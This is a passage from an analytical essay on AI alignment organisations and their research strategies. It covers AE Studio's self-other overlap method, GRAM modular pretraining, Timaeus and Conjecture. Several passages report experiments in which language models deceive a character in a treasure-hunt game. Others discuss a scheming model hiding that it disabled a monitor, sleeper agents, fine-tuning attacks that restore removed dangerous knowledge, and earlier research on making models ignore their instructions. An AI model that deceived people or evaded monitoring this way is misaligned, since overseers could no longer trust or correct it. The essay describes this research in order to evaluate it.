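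The training also changed the models' behaviour in some situations the prompts had not covered. In a treasure hunt, all three models deceived Bob almost every time before the training. Afterwards the two larger models never did, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. It is encouraging that the larger models improved more, but the three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

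Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated agent that was rewarded for luring another agent into a trap. After training, it behaved much more like an agent with no reason to deceive, even though deception was still rewarded. With enough data, the degree of overlap alone distinguished the original deceptive and honest agents every time. These agents had tiny neural networks, with two layers of 64 neurons each.

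None of these models had a hidden aim of its own. The researchers gave the language models a motive to lie, and lying meant naming one of two rooms. The results would look much the same if the models had only learned to say where the valuable object was. A scheming model might instead conceal that it had disabled a monitor, in a situation unlike anything in its training. Carauleanu and colleagues proposed a much more informative test of the method on "sleeper agents", models that hide their intentions for long periods.

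The researchers also raised the possibility that a model could deceive itself, so that its internal activity matched while its answers were still false, or that it might become inconsistent only on the prompts used in training. The measurements leave some doubt about the mechanism. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but the average difference between internal activity for self and other did not change in the blocks where the researchers first measured it. They found a reduction only after switching to the attention layers, which combine information from different words.

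Self-other overlap was a good choice for a small team because testing it took few resources and the first results were positive. AE Studio began this research in 2023, and its older website's headline for that year is Yudkowsky's description of its work as "not obviously stupid". The experiments justify that description and a larger study, but they don't yet show that the idea is crucial.

### Removable modules for dangerous knowledge

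AE Studio's modular training method has attracted more interest from a frontier developer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It deals with dual-use knowledge such as virology, which can help people develop vaccines or build weapons. A developer could train one model with virology texts for trusted laboratories and another without them for everyone else, but training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive. GRAM is meant to produce both versions from one training run.

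Each layer of a language model contains a block of artificial neurons that does part of the processing. GRAM adds a small extra block, called a module, for every dual-use subject. The layer adds up the results:

layer output = main block's output + output of each module that is switched on

When the model trains on ordinary text, its main block learns as usual. When it trains on virology, the main block and a virology module predict the next word together. The module always learns from the result, but the rest of the model learns only some of the time (half the time in the experiment on real dual-use subjects), so specialist knowledge collects mostly in the module. The researchers also switch on a random module now and then during ordinary text, so that the main block works well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or keep it for a trusted user.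 Each module can be kept or deleted separately, so four modules allow 16 versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with an ordinary model trained on everything. For each subject, they used a "compute ratio", the fraction of training the ordinary model had completed when it predicted text on that subject as well as GRAM. A ratio of 0.6 means the ordinary model matched GRAM 60% of the way through training. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and as low as possible for the others.

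The first test of GRAM used children's stories, with four of 48 topics in separate modules. Retained topics had an average ratio of 0.95, almost the same as the 0.96 for models trained separately without the unwanted topics. One removed topic had a ratio of 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with separate training. Even a model that had never seen the topic could predict those stories fairly well, because it had learned most of the language it needed from other stories. A ratio well above zero therefore doesn't mean that specialist knowledge has leaked.

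The next experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. GRAM roughly matched five separately trained models with a fifth of the training compute. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training each model on about half a million tokens, or word fragments, from the removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as the separately trained models did. A model that had learned everything and then gone through an unlearning procedure regained most of the knowledge. Removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once.

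A simpler method did about as well in the main tests. It trains a model without any dual-use texts, then adds small removable "adapters" that each learn one subject. GRAM was better when a user needed several subjects at once, and much better when half the training texts had no subject labels. In that case, removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either the adapters or separate training (lower is better). Developers rarely have perfectly labelled data, so this may be GRAM's most important advantage.

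An attack that uses half a million tokens is small, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could teach some of the knowledge even to a model that had never learned it. They have not tested GRAM in a frontier model or after the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Their scores measure how well a model predicts text, which may not reflect how much it helps someone build a weapon. Some dangerous abilities may also overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them.

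A reader of Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post asked whether GRAM would still help once models could learn continually or work out the missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that a developer could monitor what users feed into the model, and that an attacker who had to supply the knowledge would at least need more effort. But monitoring works only while the developer runs the model, and anyone can download an open-weights model and use it in private.

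GRAM also addresses a different problem from self-other overlap. It limits what people can do with a model but doesn't make the model pursue the aims its developers intend. It could contribute to alignment if developers used it to keep a model from learning how their safeguards work, which Arb Research lists as a use of unlearning.

### Who has taken up GRAM

Eight of the paper's eleven authors work at AE Studio and two at Anthropic, which helped to supply computing power for the larger experiments. AE Studio lists the paper as a "spotlight" at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that GRAM has not been used in any of the company's production models and that the company is "not sure it ever will be".

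In July 2026, Anthropic published a statement denying that it wanted to ban open-weights models. It called for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models and added that "there may be promising methods" for making open-weights models safer, giving as an example research with AE Studio on "modular training strategies". Anthropic gave no further details of the method, didn't mention GRAM by name and didn't commit to using it. In the *GRAM momentum edition* of its newsletter, AE Studio wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had pointed to the research as "one of the promising methods", which is a fair summary except that it omits the "may".

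AE Studio also reports that GRAM has been "deemed awardable" on a marketplace run by the US defence department's AI office. This makes it eligible for a contract but does not mean it has been sold.

GRAM's success is weaker evidence for the value of neglected ideas than it seems, because several groups were already working on similar methods. Alex Cloud, one of the two Anthropic authors, had published gradient routing with other colleagues in 2024. Anthropic had also shown that it could confine dual-use knowledge to a removable part of a model, and another group developed a related method at about the same time as GRAM. Anthropic might have reached a similar result without AE Studio, though perhaps later. The project is better evidence for AE Studio's practice of providing researchers with engineers and management to develop a promising idea quickly.

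### The rest of the original list

Shallow Review lists three research outputs for AE Studio, and only self-other overlap comes directly from one of the ten ideas of 2023. The other two concern the mathematics of how language models process text and when models claim to have subjective experience. It lists nothing on mapping human values from brain activity, training AI on brain signals, using AI to improve brain-computer interfaces or designing provably safe systems. Researchers at Tufts, not AE Studio, ran the neural feedback experiments described earlier.

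This doesn't show that AE Studio tried those ideas and failed. The list omits a 2024 paper on neural networks that model themselves, which AE Studio staff wrote with the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. Some of the other ideas would not normally lead to a research paper. For example, AE Studio has lobbied officials in Washington, and by 2024 its consultants were working for the interpretability company Goodfire. To judge the 2023 list, outsiders would need to know which ideas AE Studio tested, for how long, and why it stopped.

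### One idea studied in depth

Timaeus, a small research organisation, concentrated on one neglected idea, called developmental interpretability. It studies how a network's structure forms during training, whereas most interpretability researchers study the network after training. If dangerous abilities form in recognisable stages, developers might be able to catch them early.

The approach relies on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its central measurement is the local learning coefficient, written λ. Take all the settings close to the network's current ones whose error is higher by no more than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly like this:

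volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

Halving ε halves the volume if λ is 1, but cuts it about a thousandfold if λ is 10. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, which usually indicates a simpler solution. A change in λ during training can therefore be a sign that the network's internal organisation has changed, even if its error is falling smoothly.

Timaeus began with two main doubts. The first was whether researchers could estimate such quantities in large networks and whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic language models. The second was whether structure forms in sudden transitions that are detectable and common enough to study. After four months of work with Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne and several independent researchers, Timaeus reported that both doubts had shrunk considerably.

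Timaeus's later results supported that confidence. It developed more practical ways to estimate λ and checked them on networks whose exact λ is known. This work appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025. Timaeus also found that small language models learn features of text, such as common word pairs and repeated patterns, in distinct stages. Estimates of λ showed boundaries between stages that were not visible in the model's error. That study won a best-paper award at a machine-learning workshop in 2024.

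The academic recognition is good evidence that other researchers had neglected the idea for some reason other than the mathematics being useless. The idea's value for safety is much less certain, because a developer who detected a new stage would still have to work out whether it was dangerous. Adoption by a developer would show that the measurements help with a real decision, which academic interest in the science does not show.

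Timaeus also shows how a small team can examine a neglected idea without spending years on it. It listed the assumptions most likely to make the project fail and tested those first. The equivalent test for self-other overlap would be to train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether the method still made it honest.

### Why successful projects mislead

AE Studio and Timaeus are easy to write about because their projects survived. Researchers are more likely to publish an idea that works, and organisations mostly describe current projects on their websites. Reviewers sometimes drop inactive work too. The 2024 shallow review, for example, removed from its main list the agendas that had produced nothing public that year. Unusually, MIRI announced that its secret research programme had largely failed.

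Suppose self-other overlap and GRAM both count as successes. If AE Studio had tried ten ideas, its success rate would be 20%. If it had also dropped thirty others after a few weeks each, the rate would be 5%. Testing ideas quickly makes the second case more plausible, because a team is unlikely to write a paper about every three-week failure.

AE Studio's argument for trying many ideas depends on p, the chance that an idea is crucial to solving alignment. Even 5% would overstate p, because it counts positive first experiments, which are a much lower standard. Nobody has shown that either project meets the higher one. If neither does, AE Studio's record is still only weak evidence about p, since a team that tried ten independent ideas would find nothing crucial 35% of the time if p were 10%, and 90% of the time if p were 1%.

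A large funder could learn more by recording every idea before work starts and publishing what happened to each. If each project had a 10% chance of proving crucial, there would be only a 0.2% chance that none of 60 independent projects did, so 60 failures would almost rule out a rate that high. But 60 failures would have a 55% chance of happening if the rate were 1%, and a 94% chance if it were 0.1%, so they would not settle which of those was closer. To tell them apart, funders would need records of several hundred ideas and enough time to recognise a crucial one.

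## What is lost when earlier businesses and programmes are dropped

An organisation that ends a five-year-old programme may never get back the programme's staff, partners, software and any paying customers, whereas a team that abandons a three-week experiment loses little.

People easily confuse these losses with sunk costs, which are money and time that an organisation cannot recover whatever it decides. Suppose a company has spent $5 million developing a brain implant. The $5 million is sunk, so it is no reason to continue. But it may have paid for a working prototype and for engineers who know the prototype's faults. Both would help the company finish sooner, and it would lose them if it stopped.

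Other losses rarely appear in the accounts. Experienced engineers know things that nobody has written down, such as why an earlier design failed. A hospital that agreed to test the implant may not agree a second time. Any money the programme earns may be paying for the company's other research. Recruits and funders who saw one programme end early may hesitate to join or fund the next.

The loss also depends on when a programme is dropped. ARIA cancelled its search for a specialised AI team shortly before applications closed, so it wasted applicants' time but did not break up a working group. MIRI let go of a long-standing team that someone would have to rebuild if governments ever agreed to a halt.

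### A test for switching

An organisation can compare the value of staying with the value of switching:

value of staying = chance of finishing the old work in time × value of the old work

value of switching = chance of finishing the new work in time × value of the new work + chance of going back and finishing the old work in time × value of the old work

The time for the new work includes retraining, and the time for going back includes rebuilding the team. The organisation should switch if going back would take longer.

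Suppose the fifteen researchers chose the ten-year theory and are now four years into it. After running into problems, they now think the finished theory would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.10. They could move to the deception tests, which would cut it by 0.015 points, but would need a year to retrain and two more to build the tests. If transformative AI had still not arrived by then, they might return to the theory, which would take a year to restart and six more to finish. Suppose also that developers will have built the tests themselves within six years, so the team cannot finish the theory first and build the tests afterwards.

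The team gives AI a 60% chance of arriving more than three years from now, a 40% chance of taking more than six years and a 25% chance of taking more than ten.

| Choice | Calculation | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the theory | 40% × 0.03 | 0.012 |
| Switch and never go back | 60% × 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Switch, with a 50% chance of going back if AI is late | 0.009 + 50% × 25% × 0.03 | 0.013 |

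The team should switch only if its chance of going back is above 40%. A second year of retraining would reverse even the narrow advantage in the last row, because the tests would then have only about a 53% chance of being ready in time.

The table does not include the four years already spent on the theory, but those years have shortened the work still to do. A new team with the same beliefs would need ten years for the theory, which would then be worth only 0.0075 points, so it should build the tests. Two groups with the same beliefs can therefore rightly choose different projects because one has a head start.

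It can also make sense to keep a few people on the earlier work. Suppose the team has a 20% chance of returning to the theory, and keeping two of the fifteen researchers on it would raise that to 50%. The tests would lose about 0.0012 points if their value fell in proportion to the staff, while the higher chance of returning would add about 0.0023. Good records and working software might achieve some of the same benefit with less effort. The records would have some value even if no one from the team returned, provided AI systems could finish the theory.

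### How AE Studio paid for brain-computer interfaces

Judd Rosenblatt's AE Studio began in 2016. Its *Unlocking the Mind* describes the original plan, which was to earn money as a consultancy, invest the profits in start-ups that would earn more, and spend the proceeds on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). AE Studio refused venture capital and private equity because it feared that outside shareholders would push it towards quick profits. It says the plan worked better and faster than it expected.

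AE Studio began its BCI work in 2021. It did not trust companies like Meta or Neuralink to control a technology that could extend human thought, so it helped their competitors. One of these, Blackrock Neurotech, was developing an implant for people with severe paralysis, and AE Studio wrote software to interpret the implant's signals.

Sumner Norman, then AE Studio's chief neuroscientist, explained the difficulty in an interview with Freeman, in *Brain–computer interfaces*. Blackrock's implant records perhaps a couple of hundred of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons with an array of electrodes, and software has to work out from these signals what the patient is trying to do. A Stanford group had developed an application in which paralysed people tried to write by hand as they remembered doing it, and the software decoded their letters almost as fast as other people write. But the signals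 change over time, and patients had to keep recalibrating the system. AE Studio wanted the software to adapt to these changes so that patients could spend more time using it.

The company also built tools for other researchers. Its Neural Data Simulator helps developers build interfaces that respond to brain activity in real time, and its Neurotech Development Kit models how stimulation passes through the skull into the brain. AE Studio contributed to shared software for analysing brain recordings and to common data standards. Its team came first in every category of the Neural Latents Benchmark, a competition to predict brain activity, and the company put the prize money into the next round.

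These are substantial achievements for a consultancy, but they were a long way from helping anyone solve alignment. Norman expected the near-term benefits to go to people who had lost control of their bodies, and nobody had shown that an implant could make a healthy researcher better at alignment. Participants in Foresight's 2024 workshop later estimated that suitable devices were more than five years away.

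AE Studio's judgement that brain-computer interfaces would probably come too late looks sound. The company dates the change to 2022 but gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as one of the reasons, so it probably made the decision gradually. AE Studio also gave up less by leaving than a company with a unique product would have, because Blackrock, Neuralink and others would keep developing implants for patients.

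### What stopped and what continued

AE Studio's biggest change was to its plan for solving alignment, which no longer depended on enhancing people. But the company did not simply close its BCI programme. *AE and AI Alignment*, written after the change, calls BCIs "an important part" of the company's mission and says it is still debating how they should contribute to alignment.

In April 2026, AE Studio still offered to help neurotechnology companies process brain signals, design experiments and build apps for their devices. According to its *Neurotech is the next step*, the company is selective about its clients. Consulting preserves some of the expertise, but the clients decide what the experts work on. A device maker is much more likely to want better movement control for patients than a test of whether its implant helps people do research.

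AE Studio lost its most senior specialist, Norman, whom it now describes as its former chief BCI scientist. But knowledge that leaves an organisation may stay in the field. A former AE Studio staff member co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit built around one scientific project, and AE Studio later worked with it. The open-source tools also remain available, although such software gradually becomes less useful if nobody maintains it.

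Other people moved from one subject to the other within the company. Mike Vaiana, who leads the alignment research, previously developed the company's algorithm for decoding brain activity. Diogo de Lucena, the chief scientist, trained in robotics for people recovering from strokes and spinal injuries, and has since published on both BCIs and honest AI. They already knew how to find patterns in signals that nobody fully understands, which is much of what interpretability researchers do.

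AE Studio's staff had also published a paper in 2022 on tricking language models into ignoring their instructions, and it won a best-paper award at a machine-learning safety workshop. Some of the company's researchers therefore needed less retraining than pure neuroscientists would have. Neuroscience supplied both skills and ideas, including the idea of self-other overlap. The company also paid for Michael Graziano to continue his work on attention and consciousness.

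AE Studio has left open a return to brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). It expects more investment in BCIs if AI can safely automate science, and says it would then try to advance the technology quickly so that people could work on alignment more effectively. This reverses the original plan, in which BCIs would come first and help make AI safe. Under the new order, BCIs could still help make later AI systems safe, but only if the first AI that can automate science is safe enough to use.

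### Whether the consulting business protected the research

AE Studio stopped relying on brain-computer interfaces but kept the business that had paid for them. It says the profits let it explore subjects that attract little research funding. This helps a company pursue neglected ideas because it doesn't have to persuade a foundation that each one is worth trying. Apollo's leaders, by contrast, were spending much of their time on fundraising at the end of 2024.

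Most of AE Studio's employees also work in the business. The company has given its total staff as about 120, 150 and 160 at different times, so around nine in ten do something other than alignment research. Most of them would probably never have become alignment researchers, so this doesn't show that consulting has taken them away from safety. The hours that alignment researchers and their managers spend on clients would be a better measure of diversion, but AE Studio has not published that figure.

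Some client work contributes to safety. AE Studio consults for Goodfire, for example, and sees this as a way to unite the two halves of its business. A consultant on such a project helps alignment directly and earns money for other research. The benefit is smaller if Goodfire would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

Consulting profits are also fragile. In an invented example, 135 consultants each bring in $200,000 a year and cost the company $180,000. The total profit is $2.7 million, enough to fund fifteen researchers at $180,000 each. If revenue fell by 10% and the company kept all its consultants, the entire research budget would disappear. Consulting income might protect AE Studio from a foundation's change of mind, but the company might still have to dismiss researchers if its customers had a bad year.

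Short timelines make this danger worse. AE Studio sells software development, which AI systems are quickly getting better at. At first, customers may pay it more for help with AI. But if they could soon use AI to build the same software themselves, the company's income might fall just as alignment research became most urgent. A team that relies on a business should therefore ask whether the business would survive in the futures the team is preparing for. AE Studio could reduce the risk by saving money in good years or finding other funding.

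In 2025, AE Studio called its research "self-funded and independent", but outside support has become more important, such as Anthropic's computing power for the GRAM method. The company could also win US defence contracts for GRAM, and it has met members of the National Security Council.

Grants or government contracts could pay for far more research than consulting does, but they would give funders more influence over what AE Studio studies. A defence agency might well pay for research on controlling access to dangerous knowledge but have little interest in giving AI something like empathy. AE Studio also lobbies for public spending on alignment that it might itself receive, so it has a financial interest in its own policy advice, as do most research groups that ask governments for money.

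AE Studio says that, unlike some other organisations, it has no financial incentive to hasten artificial general intelligence. However, it has made some alignment-related investments and put them into its equity plan, hoping to give employees a share in a much larger "post-human economy". Its staff could therefore profit from rapid growth in AI, which may give them a small incentive, far weaker than a frontier developer's.

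### Conjecture's changes of direction

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company, in March 2022, and it later changed its research more than once. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, an online community that built some of the largest open-source language models of the time. Conjecture raised about $10 million, most of it from commercial investors. It chose to be a for-profit company so that it could grow quickly and remain free to expand its alignment research.

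The AI Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* lists the company's three initial research directions: new ways of thinking about language models, interpretability methods that would work on large models, and the history and philosophy of alignment. Conjecture's best-received work was probably an essay that described a language model as a simulator that can imitate many characters, depending on the prompt. Another project studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand.

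Conjecture looked for a promising agenda much as AE Studio does. According to an outside defender, it spent a long time on one interpretability project, was unhappy with the speed and quality of the work, and then started a new research sprint every two weeks or so. It published early findings and moved on if they weren't promising enough. After eight months, the founders published a retrospective admitting several mistakes, including putting too much effort into the essay on simulators.

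From November 2022, Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation. It aimed to build AI with limited abilities that reasons in ways people can follow. Conjecture's *Our Story* compares this approach to the Wright brothers' work on flight. Other inventors concentrated on engines, but the Wrights first built gliders they could control and land safely. In the comparison, a language model is the engine, and Conjecture wanted to build the rest of the aircraft.

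The analogy is a good argument for designing control into a system from the start, but less convincing as evidence that cognitive emulation would work. The Wrights could watch a glider crash and change the wing, whereas an AI might reason in a readable way during tests and do something else later. Gliders also worked without engines, but Conjecture's system would depend on language models for much of its ability, so it might inherit the obscure reasoning the company wanted to avoid.

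Cognitive emulation brought Conjecture's research closer to its business. In early 2023, Conjecture released Verbalize, a transcription service that had little to do with alignment, and critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products. But Conjecture argued that companies wanted AI that behaved predictably, so a successful emulation system would be both safer and easier to sell. Apollo later made a similar case for its monitoring software.

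Conjecture lost many of its interpretability researchers because of its new direction. One was Lee Sharkey, who was lead author on the sparse autoencoder work and continued his research at Apollo and then at Goodfire. Conjecture and Apollo each lost a specialist team, but the field kept much of the knowledge because other organisations hired the researchers. A researcher in a subject with only one employer would have had nowhere to continue the work. The two people who wrote the simulator essay had left Conjecture by the end of 2022.

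### Conjecture and its critics

In mid-2023, two anonymous critics argued that Conjecture had grown too quickly, from four people to at least 22, before it had found research that justified such a large team. They expected the company to need to change direction again, and warned that its size would make this harder because managers would have more people to redeploy and staff would defend their existing projects. They recommended that it stop hiring junior staff until it found an agenda that other alignment researchers also thought worth expanding.

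The critics were also unsure that cognitive emulation was feasible. Conjecture kept some details secret because it thought they could help people build dangerous AI, so outsiders had little to assess. This is a serious problem for the switching test, because an organisation's leaders may have good private evidence that a new programme is better, but staff and funders have to take their word for it. The critics suggested showing the details to a few trusted researchers, which would have reduced the problem without publishing anything dangerous.

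Conjecture's leaders called the criticism a "hit piece". They agreed that their research output had been weak, as they had already said publicly, but objected that the critics were judging strategies the company had abandoned. They also disputed that a commercial AI company would add to the race towards more powerful systems. They argued that the main danger came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which they said were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and that anyone worried about a race should campaign to ban superintelligence.

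Conjecture was right, as its critics had already said, that a frontier developer contributes far more to the race than a small start-up. But its reply did not settle whether it could satisfy its investors without making AI more capable. If one of its products succeeded, competitors could copy it using stronger models. Conjecture would then have to train stronger models itself or buy access from the companies it opposed. Its defenders thought the investors understood the safety mission, but a sceptic answered that it was reasonable to assume venture capitalists wanted a profit.

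The defender who described the research sprints made the stronger objection that an organisation looking for rare breakthroughs will usually have little to show at first, so early failures are weak evidence against it. The critics replied that funders must judge it by something, and that $10 million and twenty people were a lot to support on speculation alone. Both points are reasonable, and a funder could resolve the conflict by agreeing with the organisation in advance how long the search should last and what findings would justify more staff.

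In March 2026, Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending. He stepped down as chief executive and became US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. In June, Conjecture still said it had a dedicated team working on cognitive emulation, but the newest article on its website dated from December 2024, so the description was probably out of date.

Conjecture may have closed because it ran out of money, failed to build the system or decided that campaigning was more urgent. Each reason would offer a different lesson, so the closure alone doesn't prove that cognitive emulation was a bad idea. The easiest thing for Leahy to take with him was his experience of speaking to politicians and the press. He had attended the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and worked with ControlAI on its campaign for a pause. He can use that experience directly in his new job, but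 a half-built emulation system is of use only if someone else wants to finish it.

AE Studio could change direction more easily than Conjecture because its main source of income did not depend on brain-computer interfaces. Conjecture's products and research both depended on building useful AI systems, so when its founders changed the research, they also had to change much of what they hoped to sell.

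### What 80,000 Hours gave up

The careers charity 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to give advice on many others. In April 2025, it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It would do little or no further research into careers unrelated to AI.

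80,000 Hours acknowledged that this would leave other problems more neglected. It said there was room for new organisations to give careers advice on biosecurity and nuclear security, and mentioned two existing groups, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, that help people work on other problems. Telling others about a gap before leaving it is good practice, but someone still has to found the new organisation, raise the money and earn readers' trust, work that 80,000 Hours had spent years doing.

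The charity changed some programmes more than others. Its advisers were already giving priority to people interested in AI, so they had little to change. The job board could keep listing non-AI roles, with stricter standards, because this took almost no time away from finding jobs in AI. But an author who spent a month writing about nuclear weapons could not spend that month on AI, so the charity sharply raised the standard for new articles and podcasts on other subjects. It kept the old ones available online.

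It also decided to publish its general career guide. The book was nearly finished and already had a publisher, so most of the work was done and most of the benefit was still to come. Under a strict rule against work unrelated to AI, that benefit would have been lost. The same book might not have been worth starting in 2025.

80,000 Hours suggested that other organisations consider whether their actions match their best guess about when transformative AI will arrive, and whether they need results sooner or a plan that would still make sense after AI had changed the world. These questions are useful even to groups that don't work on AI. A malaria charity, for example, might keep its purpose but avoid a fifteen-year construction project. The advice doesn't imply that everyone should move to AI, and 80,000 Hours says personal circumstances and skills still matter.

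The charity described its decision as a bet that might not pay off. It set a fairly high threshold for changing course again and planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing. These would include new evidence about AI's progress and about whether the charity was having the effect it wanted. If the signs are specific enough, choosing them beforehand makes it harder for leaders to explain away bad results. For example, "fewer than fifty readers a year move into AI safety jobs" would be a much better test than "our influence is disappointing".

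### The cost of changing direction repeatedly

The forecast behind the decision soon changed. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote of artificial general intelligence arriving by 2030. It then changed this to "within the next decade", because it had come to think that AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but it kept the strategy. Later that year, the AI Futures Project twice moved its own forecasts earlier. An organisation that rebuilt its programme after each revision would have changed direction several times in 2026.

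A team that changes subject loses output while it retrains. If retraining takes a year and the team then works in the new subject for two years, the new work must be 50% more valuable per year than the old work to make up for the lost year. If the team then goes back and spends another year recovering its old skills, it will have been productive for only two of the four years, and the new work must have been twice as valuable per year. A team that expects to change again soon should therefore require a much larger improvement before it moves.

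A series of changes can be a mistake even if each one looks sensible by itself. In the earlier example, the fifteen researchers counted the chance of returning to the theory as a benefit. If a new forecast could also lead them to abandon the tests before finishing, the tests would be worth less than the table shows. Leaders are likely to overlook this because they usually think their latest forecast will last.

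A team can partly protect its programme by deciding how far its forecast must move before it reconsiders the work. For example, the fifteen researchers might review their chance of finishing in time once a year and stay with the theory unless that chance fell below 30%. They should still respond immediately to proof that the theory is wrong, because a fatal flaw would make the work useless whenever transformative AI arrived, whereas a new forecast changes only the chance that the work will be ready.

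Frequent changes of direction are especially hard on specialists. Someone who joined Conjecture in early 2022 to work on interpretability would have seen the company adopt a different agenda before the end of the year. Specialists who expect that to happen again may choose a larger employer, or avoid subjects that take a long time to learn. With less expertise to lose, the organisation will find it easier to change direction, but it will have fewer people who can do difficult research.
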